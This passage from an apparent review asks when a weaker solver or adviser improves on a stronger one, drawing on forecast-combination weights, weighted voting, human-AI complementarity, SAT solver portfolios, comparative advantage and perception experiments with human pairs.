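Only the weaker partner helps, because its single move is one the strong solver doesn't have. But it can't help often, because when the strong solver is stuck at a point worth 94, the point seven steps ahead is higher at most 6% of the time. The average gain on a random ring is therefore only a few tenths of a point, although it could be much larger on a problem that needed that jump.

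Better planning can make even this partner redundant. The agents in the simulation look only one jump ahead. A strong solver that looked two jumps ahead would reach the same point by combining jumps of 3 and 4, even if the point in between was low. So a weak solver's unusual move helps only if the strong solver cannot construct an equivalent from what it already knows.

It is hard to say how often this happens with real solvers. Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to choosing explorers for unmapped country without knowing how rugged the land is or what methods people use to explore. He also doubts that real people's methods are spread across all the possibilities, as random agents' jumps are, because people with similar education and training tend to approach problems in similar ways. If so, a novice trained in the expert's field is likely to resemble the first partner, while someone from another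 trade has a better chance of resembling the second.

The argument also depends on a weak agent recognising a higher point when it sees one. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, drop the assumption that everyone values solutions alike. Their simulated scientists do best when they share every approach they have explored, including those they consider worthless, because somebody else may find a use for them. A weak solver with poor judgement might also do better to pass on everything it finds and let the strong one choose. However, the simulated scientists disagree because they have different legitimate standards, not because some are mistaken, and they all search in the same way. The model also leaves out the time it takes to look through one another's discarded ideas.

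## Combining answers when nobody can check them

The models of group search assume that every agent can recognise a better solution. In judgement tasks, where nobody can tell which answer is better, a group has to combine its members' answers, knowing at most how often and how badly each member has been wrong before. Statisticians and economists have worked out when a weaker member's opinion improves the combined answer and how much weight that opinion should get.

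### The best weight for a weaker estimate

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a lower average squared error than either original set. The same method works for any two estimates of one quantity, as long as neither is too high or too low on average.

Let *S* be the spread (standard deviation) of the strong solver's errors, *W* the spread of the weak solver's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. The team gives a weight of *k* to the weak estimate and 1 − *k* to the strong one. The variance of the team's error, which here equals its average squared error, is

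(1 − *k*)²*S*² + *k*²*W*² + 2*k*(1 − *k*)ρ*SW*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the best weight:

*k* = (*S*² − ρ*SW*) / (*S*² + *W*² − 2ρ*SW*).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The weak estimate should therefore get a positive weight only if ρ is below *S*/*W*. This limit falls as the gap in ability grows.

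The table shows the results for spreads of 1 and 3. The strong solver alone has a variance of 1.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the weak estimate | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 3.85 |

If the errors are independent, a weak estimate with a spread of 3 can reduce the variance by 10%. If the spread were 10, the best weight for the weak estimate would be about 0.01 and the reduction only 1%.

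At a correlation of 1/3, the weak estimate is useless. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives an example that explains why. Suppose the weak estimate is the strong one plus random noise, as if an assistant had misread the expert's figure. It then contains no new information, and with these spreads the correlation between the two solvers' errors is exactly 1/3.

When the correlation is above 1/3, the best weight on the weak estimate is negative, and the estimate becomes useful again. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, the strong solver's estimate is 100 and the weak solver's is 108. When the strong solver is too high by 1, the weak solver is too high by 1.8 on average, so a weak estimate above the strong one suggests that both are too high. The best combined estimate is 1.125 × 100 − 0.125 × 108 = 99, which is lower than either. Some language-model methods also subtract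 a weaker model's output.

### When the weights are wrong

With ideal weights, a team never does worse than its best member, because it can always give everyone else a weight of zero. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) gives the formal version of this result for any number of unbiased forecasts. But a real team has to choose its weights without knowing the exact spreads and correlations.

The variance formula is a parabola in *k*, the weak solver's weight, so the team beats the strong solver only if *k* lies between zero and twice its best value. If the errors are independent, with a spread of 1 for the strong solver and 3 for the weak one, *k* must be below 0.2. Equal weighting sets *k* to 0.5, which makes the variance 2.5 times that of the strong solver alone. A plain average of two independent estimates helps only if the weak solver's spread is less than about 1.7 times the strong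 solver's. The formula for a pair's sensitivity in perception experiments implies a similar limit.

Misjudging the correlation can also increase the variance by more than the right weight would have reduced it. If a team assumes a correlation of 0.6 and uses a weight of −0.125, but the errors are independent, the variance is 1.41. If it makes the opposite mistake, using a weight of 0.1 when the correlation is 0.6, the variance is 1.22. In both cases the right weight would have reduced it to 0.9. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that anyone using negative weights needs to know the correlation accurately.

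Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that estimates of how forecasters' errors vary together can be very unstable without a large data set, especially when the correlations are high, as they often are in economics. Many forecasters therefore replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that this often helps in practice, although it isn't ideal in theory, and that a cut-off other than zero can work better. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method improved unemployment forecasts by more than 20% compared with equal weighting. However, this evidence is about professionals, and when one forecaster is far better than the rest, equal weighting is much easier to beat than the best forecaster alone.

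Many weak solvers can make up for a wide gap in accuracy, but only if their errors are independent. The average of nine independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 3, is as accurate as one strong estimate with a standard deviation of 1. Giving the strong estimate and this average equal weight halves the variance. A plain average of all the estimates, including the strong one, is more accurate than the strong estimate alone once there are at least eight independent weak ones.

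But suppose the weak solvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and are independent of the strong solver's. The variance of the weak solvers' average then never falls below 4.5, however many there are. Even with ideal weights, adding them can reduce the team's variance only to 0.82. A plain average of a very large team has a variance of about 4.5, because the strong solver hardly counts in it.

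### Voting alongside an expert

For yes-or-no questions, the best rule is a weighted vote. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members have the same aims but different abilities. They proved that a voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight proportional to

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for an answer then multiplies that answer's odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

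With natural logarithms, an expert who is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60, and a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The expert should therefore prevail against eleven such voters even if they all disagree with the expert, but twelve unanimous voters should overrule the expert. In a group with exactly twelve voters, all of them vote against the expert in about 4 cases in 100,000, and they are right in only 57% of those, so the ideal rule raises the group's accuracy by about five in a million. A hundred independent voters would cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.3%.

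An independent estimate of a number should always get some weight, even if it is weak, but a weak vote may make no difference to the best group decision. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best rule is to always follow the third voter, whose vote outweighs the other two combined. If the first voter improves from 55% to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

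A simple majority vote can do much worse than the expert alone when the gap in ability is large. Suppose the 99% expert votes with two people who are each independently right 60% of the time. Both weak voters are right in 36% of cases, so the majority is right however the expert votes. In another 48%, exactly one of them is right, so the expert's vote decides. The majority is therefore right 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.99 = 83.5% of the time, more than 15 points below the expert's own accuracy.

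In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show that a simple majority of three voters beats the expert among them only if the other two have more combined weight than the expert. If the expert is right 99% of the time, two equally able partners would each have to be right about 91% of the time for the majority to do better.

Weak voters are more useful when there are two experts. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either expert alone. With the best weights, the two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when the experts disagree. The group is then right 92.7% of the time.

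Correlation can change these results in either direction. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a voter picked at random is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. A unanimous vote must be wrong, so reversing unanimous decisions raises the figure to 82%. Voters who tend to make the same mistakes add less than independent voters would, so Shapley and Grofman recommend treating each correlated bloc as a single voter, with a weight that depends on the bloc's overall accuracy.

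A vote alone also doesn't show how sure the voter is. An expert who is right 99% of the time overall may be only 55% sure about a few difficult cases. On those, a weak voter who is right 60% of the time should prevail, with a weight of 0.41 against the expert's 0.20. But this works only if the weak voter is still right 60% of the time on cases the expert finds hard, and if the two still err independently. The theorem of Peng and colleagues implies that accurate confidence reports are not enough to guarantee this.

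### The diversity prediction theorem

People often cite Hong and Page's theorem about group search together with another of their results, the *diversity prediction theorem*. It applies to any set of numerical estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity.

Diversity here means the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's average. The proof starts from the fact that each member's error is the group's error plus the difference between that member's estimate and the group's average. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel, because differences from an average add up to zero.

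Suppose the strong solver's estimate is 1 too high and the weak solver's is 3 too low. The group's estimate, their average, is 1 too low, so its squared error is 1. The members' average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and their diversity is 4. If the weak solver's estimate were 3 too high instead, the members' average squared error would still be 5, but their diversity would be 1 and the group's squared error would be 4.

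The average of a group's estimates is never less accurate than its average member. This guarantee is of little use when the members differ greatly in ability, because the average member is then much worse than the best one. On any one question, the plain average of two estimates beats the stronger one only if they err in opposite directions and the weak solver's error is less than three times as large.

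Romaniega objects to the way people use the theorem to argue for diversity. Diversity and the members' average squared error both depend on the same estimates, so we can't assume that one can increase while the other stays fixed. If the weak solver in the example is 5 too low instead of 3, diversity rises from 4 to 9, but the members' average squared error rises from 5 to 13, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 4. In Romaniega's own example, diversity more than triples and the group's squared error becomes over forty times larger.

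Page said in a lecture that the madness of crowds comes from "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". Romaniega replies that a crowd can also be badly wrong when its members disagree widely, if their individual errors are even larger. He acknowledges that Page gets this right in *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page advises against simply choosing the most diverse group. The objection is sound, and it matters most for very weak solvers, whose estimates can add a lot of diversity just by being far from the truth.

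### Averaging, choosing and agreeing

The average of two estimates can be closer to the truth than either one, because the truth may lie between them. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares teams with an imaginary oracle that picks the better of the members' answers in every case. A team that selects one of its members' answers can't beat this oracle, but a team that merges numerical estimates sometimes can.

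The true answer to a yes-or-no question is always 0 or 1, so it can't lie between two probabilities. A merged probability that lies between two others is therefore never better than the better of the two in any single case. The team may still achieve synergy, because that only requires beating the best member's average result, not matching the oracle, which takes the better answer in every case.

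To beat the oracle, the team's probability has to fall outside the range of its members' probabilities, which is reasonable when they agree for different reasons. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and give a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined a patient and raises the alarm, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both raise it independently, the probability is 83.1%. But if the AI always reaches the doctor's conclusion because it relies on the same evidence, the probability remains 6.5% when both raise the alarm.

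### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating shared evidence as independent confirmation is called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues modeled a person who makes this mistake when using an AI system's advice. In the model, the person and the AI each have some of the many equally informative clues about an unknown number, and each reports the average of their own clues. A solver's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its error, and is proportional to the number of clues it has. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

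An ideal combiner would allow for the overlap and could never do worse with extra information, because it could ignore that information, but a real one may do worse. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and similar measures, the actual benefit of the AI's advice to a person equals the value of its new information minus the loss from misusing it. If the loss is greater, the person would have done better without the advice.

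Two thresholds follow from this. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's precision and τ_A for the AI's. The *augmentation threshold* is the AI precision above which its advice improves the person's answers:

(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If the overlap is below one half, this is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. The *automation threshold* is the AI precision above which the AI does better alone than the person does with its advice:

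[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ.

The pair beats both of its members only when the AI's precision lies between the two thresholds. If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67, the thresholds are 0.68 and 1.10, so the AI can be at most 10% more precise than the person. The AI can be nearly six times as precise when the overlap is 0.1, but the pair cannot beat both members at any AI precision when the overlap is above 0.75.

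For a very strong AI, it is more helpful to ask what share of the person's clues the AI already has. Rearranging the formulas shows that the pair beats the AI alone only if this share is below

1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_A)).

When the AI is far more precise than the person, the second term is close to zero, so the limit is about one half. The table compares the team's average squared error with that of the AI alone for an example in which τ₀ and τ_H are 1 and τ_A is 10.

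| Share of the person's clues that the AI already has | Ideal combiner | Person who neglects correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% lower | 8.3% lower |
| Half | 2.3% lower | 0.7% lower |
| All | The same | 6.9% higher |

A much weaker partner who ignores the correlation between their evidence and a strong AI's can still improve the AI's answer slightly, if the AI lacks most of what the partner knows. A partner who knows nothing new makes the answer worse by counting the same evidence twice.

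Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI systems keep improving while people get no better at using them. This follows if the overlap stays the same as the AI improves, because the AI then acquires more and more of the person's clues. But their model allows for clues that the AI can never obtain, such as some of what a doctor observes in person. If these make up more than half of what the person knows, the formula above implies that the pair will beat the AI alone, however many of the other clues the AI acquires.

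The model makes the generous assumption that the person knows exactly how precise the AI is. If the true answers eventually become available, a team can estimate both precision and correlation from past cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a model for combining human and machine classifications that accounts for how each expresses confidence. The method in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* learns the correlation between human and machine judgements from the data.

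Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a decision-maker can do without such a record. Their decision-maker knows only that the adviser's answers have at least some minimum covariance with the truth. If the two solvers' errors are independent or negatively correlated, a small enough weight on the advice is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when

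shared error < minimum covariance with the truth × share of noise in the decision-maker's own estimates.

Shared error here means the largest plausible covariance between the two solvers' errors, and the share of noise is the fraction of the variance in the decision-maker's estimates that comes from error. Byun and Wilder consider a person taking advice from an AI, but the mathematics is the same for a strong solver taking advice from a weak one. If only 2% of the variance in the strong solver's estimates is noise, the shared error must be less than 2% of the adviser's minimum covariance with the truth. A very good solver can therefore hardly ever use advice of unknown quality safely unless the adviser makes different mistakes.

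Byun and Wilder also found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation substantially but didn't consistently remove it.

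## Search algorithms, limited time and comparative advantage

When a team has a reliable checker, a wrong answer only wastes time. But time is often short, and the strong solver could have used the time spent on a weak solver's idea. Computer scientists have studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing time among algorithms of unequal strength, and economists have a much older theory about how to divide different kinds of work among unequal workers.

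### Algorithm portfolios

An *algorithm portfolio* is a set of algorithms for the same kind of problem. A user can run them side by side, run them in turn, or let a program pick one for each problem. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) and Gomes and Selman (2001). Portfolios work because one algorithm may be far faster than another on one problem and far slower on the next.

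Suppose a strong algorithm solves 90 of 100 problems within ten minutes each but would need days for each of the other ten. If the limit is an hour per problem, its last 50 minutes on each of those ten are wasted. A weak algorithm might solve only 20 of the 100 problems when given 50 minutes for each. If two of those 20 are among the ten the strong algorithm fails to solve, giving the weak algorithm the last 50 minutes raises the total to 92 without using any extra time.

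Much of the evidence comes from the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The solver must find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for scheduling and for verifying hardware and software.

Both a proposed set of values and a proof that no solution exists can be checked reliably. Checking the values is quick, because one only has to put them into the formula. Checking the proof can take much longer. At the 2025 SAT Competition, proof checkers had 45,000 seconds per problem, compared with 5,000 for the solvers.

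### Weak solvers that fill gaps

In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (2012), Xu and colleagues built a portfolio called SATzilla from solvers entered in the 2011 SAT contest. SATzilla measures up to 115 features of a formula, such as its size. For each pair of solvers, 99 decision trees trained on other problems vote on which will do better, and SATzilla runs the solver with the most votes overall.

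SATzilla had 5,000 seconds per problem, including the time for measuring features, and each solver alone had the same. It solved 75.3% of the problems from industrial applications, against 71.7% for its best component. On "crafted" problems, which people had designed to be difficult, it solved 66.0% against 49.7%, and on random formulas 80.8% against 60.3%. This is synergy with equal time per problem, not counting the computation used for training.

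Xu and colleagues measured each solver's *marginal contribution*, the share of problems the portfolio solves with that solver minus the share it solves without it. The percentages in the table leave out problems that none of the component solvers could solve.

| Solver | Type of problem | Solved alone | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clasp2 | Crafted | 67.4% | 2.7% |
| Sol | Crafted | 52.5% | 8.1% |
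| Sathys | Crafted | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Glucose2 | Application | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| MPhaseSAT64 | Application | 79.4% | 1.6% |
| Sparrow | Random | 73.6% | 4.9% |
| MPhaseSAT_M | Random | 73.0% | 0.2% |

Sol came only 11th of 24 in the contest, but it contributed more than any other solver in the table, solving about 14 crafted problems that no other component could. Glucose2 won the application category, but the portfolio would have solved only about one fewer problem without it, because most of its rivals had a similar design. Sathys, the weakest crafted solver, added nothing, so a low-ranked solver does not necessarily add anything to a portfolio.

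The gap between Sol and Clasp2 is only 15 points. In the 2007 contest, the gap between two other solvers, Minisat and TTS, was larger. Minisat solved 72 problems and TTS solved 39, but those 39 included 12 that no other entrant could solve.

Two solvers in the 2011 portfolio had slightly negative marginal contributions. The checker can reject a wrong answer, but SATzilla has to choose a solver before there is any answer to check, and an extra candidate can make that choice worse.

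Marginal contributions can also be misleading when two solvers are nearly identical. The portfolio included two versions of a solver called March. Without either one, the portfolio lost at most 0.2% of the problems, but without both it lost 4.0%. Fréchette and colleagues therefore recommend the *Shapley value*, which averages a solver's marginal contribution over every order in which the solvers could join the portfolio. If we count solved problems, this amounts to splitting one point per problem equally among the solvers that can solve it.

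By this measure, a solver called minipure came second among the 28 entrants in the application track of the 2013 contest. It solved 156 problems, the third-lowest total, while the winner solved 231. Many of those 156 must have been problems that relatively few other entrants could solve.

However, the Shapley value can greatly overstate what a weak solver adds to a team that already has a strong one. In the earlier example with solo scores of 95 and 40, the weak solver's Shapley value is 21, although it adds only 2 problems to those the strong one can solve. Likewise, minipure solved just one problem that none of the other 27 solvers could.

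*A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) examines which partner would most help the strongest solver in the MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for programs that solve problems with many constraints, such as timetabling. The best partner for the top-ranked solver, OR-Tools, was the low-ranked Yuck, which raised the score from 49.8% to 62.0%. OR-Tools' CP-SAT solver has since won three gold medals, according to MiniZinc (2026).

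### A mixed team or more copies

The other way to use extra processors is to run more copies of the strong solver. *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, 2025) compared the two approaches on 400 SAT problems, using 3,072 processor cores and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. A team that ran only Kissat, the best sequential solver of 2024, solved 318 problems. A team that divided the same cores among Kissat and two other solvers, CaDiCaL and Lingeling, solved 335.

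Lingeling solved 17 problems in under a second that were very hard or infeasible for Kissat. Two were versions of the pigeonhole problem, which asks for a proof that, for example, eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten. Lingeling has a special method for constraints that involve counting. None of the teams used Lingeling alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much weaker it is than Kissat overall.

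Schreiber and colleagues also redesigned the Kissat team, which then solved 334 problems. One core now simplifies the problem while the others search, instead of every core repeating the same preparation. The copies of Kissat have almost the same settings, but they share the dead ends they find, so they don't all repeat the same search. Copies of the best agent in Hong and Page's model add nothing because they can't divide the work like this.

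Reorganising the strong solver's copies therefore helped almost as much as adding other solvers. But the redesigned team made up for its weakness on Lingeling's 17 problems by solving other problems that the mixed team missed. The two improvements are at least partly separate, so a team with both might do better.

A version of the new design won the parallel track of the 2025 SAT contest by only about 3%, according to *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) by SAtRes, the Karlsruhe research group that develops the system. Even this nearly uniform team included a few copies of YalSAT, a local search program that can find solutions but can't prove that none exist.

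*Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 sequential track solved 276 problems within a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The 32-core winner solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each, and an 800-core system solved 301 within 200 seconds each. The 800-core system had 32 times as much computation per problem as the sequential winner and used it mostly to get answers sooner. The sequential and 32-core winners both used Satsuma, which removes symmetries from a formula before the search begins. Satsuma is not a SAT solver, so it would score close to zero alone.

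Once a strong solver's developers adopt a weaker program's method, the weaker program may have nothing left to add. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that later SAT solvers are often improved versions of earlier ones. It therefore uses a form of the Shapley value that accounts for when each solver appeared.

Contests in related fields give mixed results. The theorem prover Vampire won every division of the main contest for such programs in both 2025 and 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). But in one 2025 division, Vampire solved 449 problems and a rival called E solved 395, including seven that no other program solved, according to results published by the problem library TPTP. Vampire had no unique solutions, possibly because an older version of it also competed and solved many of the same problems.

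Programs in the 2026 Model Checking Contest analyse the possible behaviour of systems such as file stores and supply chains. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that in every category, the same program won both the award for the most correct results and the award for the most results that no other program found.

That contest also shows that it is harder for a weak solver to help when its answers are difficult to check. A result that only one program gives earns points only if at least 99.997% of that program's assessable results are correct. A newcomer called TY was right 99.67% of the time overall, so the results that only it gave earned no points.

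### Comparative advantage

A portfolio needs a weak solver only if that solver can do something the strong one can't in the time available. The economic theory of *comparative advantage* explains why a weak agent can be useful even if the strong one is better at everything. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than the other agent would.

Suppose two agents can spend their time either solving problems or doing routine checks:

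| Agent | Problems per hour | Checks per hour | Problems given up per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Weak | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The strong agent is 100 times as fast as the weak agent at solving problems but only 20 times as fast at checking. If the weak agent spends an hour on ten checks, it saves the strong agent three minutes, which is enough to solve five more problems. If the weak agent spent that hour solving problems, it would solve only one.

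If every solution needs a check, the strong agent working alone can finish about 67 problems an hour, spending 40 minutes solving and 20 checking. With one weak assistant, it can finish 70. Ten assistants could do all the checking and raise the total to 100, but an eleventh would have nothing to check.

The assistant is useful only if explaining the checks and listening to the results takes the strong agent less than three minutes per hour of the assistant's work. The strong agent must also be able to rely on the checks, since repeating them would use up the time saved.

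This limit becomes stricter as the gap grows. If the strong agent becomes ten times as fast at both tasks, the ten checks are still worth five problems, but they save it only 18 seconds. A person can hardly ask a question and hear the answer in that time. The arrangement then works only if the strong agent can do other work while it communicates, or if one briefing covers many hours of checking.

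### When the strong agent can be copied

So far, the strong agent's time has been fixed. If its owner can run another copy for $2 an hour, that copy could do the weak agent's hour of checking in three minutes, for ten cents. The weak agent's hour is therefore worth ten cents, no matter how valuable the five extra problems are. A person who costs $20 an hour would be worth hiring for this work only if a copy cost more than $400 an hour.

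Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computation. In his model, as computing resources grow, a worker's wage approaches what the computing power needed to replace that worker could earn in its best other use. Labour's share of total income approaches zero.

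Workers can receive a tiny share of income and still have good wages. If 1% of all computation could replace everyone's work, workers would receive roughly 1% of income. If computation then grew a hundredfold and wages stayed the same, workers' share would fall to about 0.01%.

Restrepo also thinks people may keep some jobs indefinitely. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computation may go to more important uses such as reducing existential risks.

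The case for lasting comparative advantage also starts from the fact that computation has other uses. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the common analogy that AGI is to people as people are to ants. Some argue that even such unequal parties could trade usefully, because an AGI that spends its time on one task must give up another. By this argument, people will have something to offer however capable AI becomes.

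The argument shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not how much the weaker side will earn. Suppose there is only enough computing power for 1,000 copies of the strong agent, and all of them are solving problems worth $10 each. Another hour of a copy's time would be worth $1,000, and the weak agent's ten checks would be worth $50. If new computers cut the cost of a copy to $2 an hour, the same checks are worth ten cents again.

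The disagreement is therefore largely about how scarce computation will remain. In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe his results as predictions about a world with abundant computing resources. While computation is scarce, it may be worth giving people even work that an AI could do much faster. Once computation is abundant, that work may be worth less than a person needs to live on.

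The cost of another copy of the stronger solver limits a weak agent's value only for work that the copy can do. Restrepo's definition of AGI assumes that copies can do all valuable work, but copies of current solvers cannot. If a problem is infeasible for Kissat, another thousand copies of it may be useless, and a single core running Lingeling can be worth as much as the solution.

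## Experiments with human groups of unequal ability

The formulas for combining judgements give the best weight for a weaker partner's opinion, but partners seldom know that weight and usually settle disagreements by talking. Psychologists and management researchers have measured how well such discussion works. Few of their experiments deliberately created a large gap in ability, and the clearest used a very simple visual task.

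### Two observers and a faint target

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays in quick succession, each for 85 milliseconds. Both displays had six striped patches in a circle, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately judged which display contained that patch. If the two disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer, and then learned the correct answer.

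Each pair gave one answer per trial and had no way to check it when deciding. The researchers measured *sensitivity*, or how sharply a person's answers change as the difference in contrast grows. Someone with twice the sensitivity can reach the same accuracy with half the difference in contrast.

In 15 pairs where the weaker partner had more than half the stronger one's sensitivity, the joint answers were more sensitive than the better member's own. In another 14 pairs, the partners could see each other's choices but couldn't talk, and they did no better than the better member alone. A further 11 pairs talked but never learned the correct answers, and they still gained. The benefit therefore came from talking, and Bahrami and colleagues think the partners were telling each other how sure they felt.

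### Two formulas for a pair's sensitivity

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the partners' sensitivities. If each could pass on exactly what they saw and how reliable their eyesight was, the pair's sensitivity would be

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

This is never lower than the better member's sensitivity. The same formula describes how one brain combines sight and touch.

Bahrami and colleagues proposed that people share only their confidence, which gives a different result:

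(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

To derive the formula, suppose the true difference in contrast is *c*, and each person perceives *c* plus random noise with a spread of σ. Each person's sensitivity, *s*, is 1/σ. A person's confidence is the perceived difference divided by σ, so it averages *cs* and has noise with a spread of 1. The pair adds the two confidences and picks a display by the sign of the total. The total averages *c*(*s*₁ + *s*₂), and its noise has a spread of √2 because the partners' noises are independent. Dividing the average by the spread and leaving out *c* gives the formula, (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

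By this formula, the pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner has at least √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. Below that, the weaker partner's opinion counts for too much. For example, if the weaker partner's errors have three times the spread of the better one's, adding confidences gives the weaker partner's perception a weight of 0.25, but including it helps only if its weight is below 0.2.

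The table shows what the two formulas imply when the difference in contrast is just large enough for the stronger partner to be right 95% of the time.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity, as a share of the stronger's | Weaker partner alone | Pair that shares everything | Pair that shares only confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 60% | 83.8% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 40% | 74.5% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
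| 20% | 62.9% | 95.3% | 91.9% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 87.8% |

The partner in the last row sees nothing useful but mistakes random noise for a faint impression. That costs the pair seven percentage points.

### Noise for one partner

The two formulas differ most when the gap between partners is large, so Bahrami and colleagues created large gaps by adding visual noise to the displays. On each trial, the noise went at random to one partner's display, to both or to neither, and the participants weren't told. When both displays were equally clear, the 11 pairs did better than their better member. When only one display was noisy, the pairs gained nothing on average, and most pairs whose weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than the stronger partner alone. The formula for sharing confidence predicted the results well, while the formula for sharing everything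 overestimated the pairs' performance.

These participants had little chance of knowing whose display was noisy on a given trial. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) therefore tested both partners first and added noise to the less sensitive partner's display on every trial. After each of the 128 trials, both partners saw who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member, although the feedback could have shown them that they should let that person decide every time.

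Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people who talk to each other tend to treat their opinions as equally reliable. The stronger partner may feel obliged to treat the other as an equal, or the weaker one may want to contribute. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and all its participants were men who already knew their partners.

Another 15 pairs had the same one-sided noise but weren't allowed to talk. Each person marked a choice on a line, moving the marker farther from the centre, up to five steps, to show greater confidence. When the two disagreed, they saw each other's marks and took turns deciding for the pair. These pairs did significantly better than the pairs who talked, and about as well as their better member.

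Pairs who used the confidence scale still did not reliably beat their better member, so the scale prevented a much weaker partner from doing harm but did not make that partner useful. When both partners had equally clear displays, pairs who only talked gained clearly, while the gain for pairs who only used the scale fell just short of statistical significance. Doing both led to a smaller gain than talking alone, possibly because rating one's confidence takes effort.

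Confidence is a useful guide only if it goes with accuracy. *Does interaction matter?* describes a study of pairs who never interacted, in which always taking the more confident person's answer gave better results than the better member alone. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews research by Koriat which found that pairs also follow confidence when it is misleading, and can then do worse than one person. A weak solver who is often wrong is therefore more dangerous if they are also confident in their wrong answers.

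### Tasks with few false alarms

A weaker observer may be more useful when people rarely report something that isn't there. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, Kawachi and Kawachi (2026) showed 22 pairs of friends two alternating pictures and asked whether an object appeared in only one of them. People noticed 53% of the changes alone and 70% together, with a false alarm rate of about 1% in both cases. The pairs were also more sensitive than their better members.

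In a follow-up experiment, 26 people working alone answered twice, with 15 seconds between the answers. Their second answers were no better, so extra time to think doesn't explain the pairs' gain.

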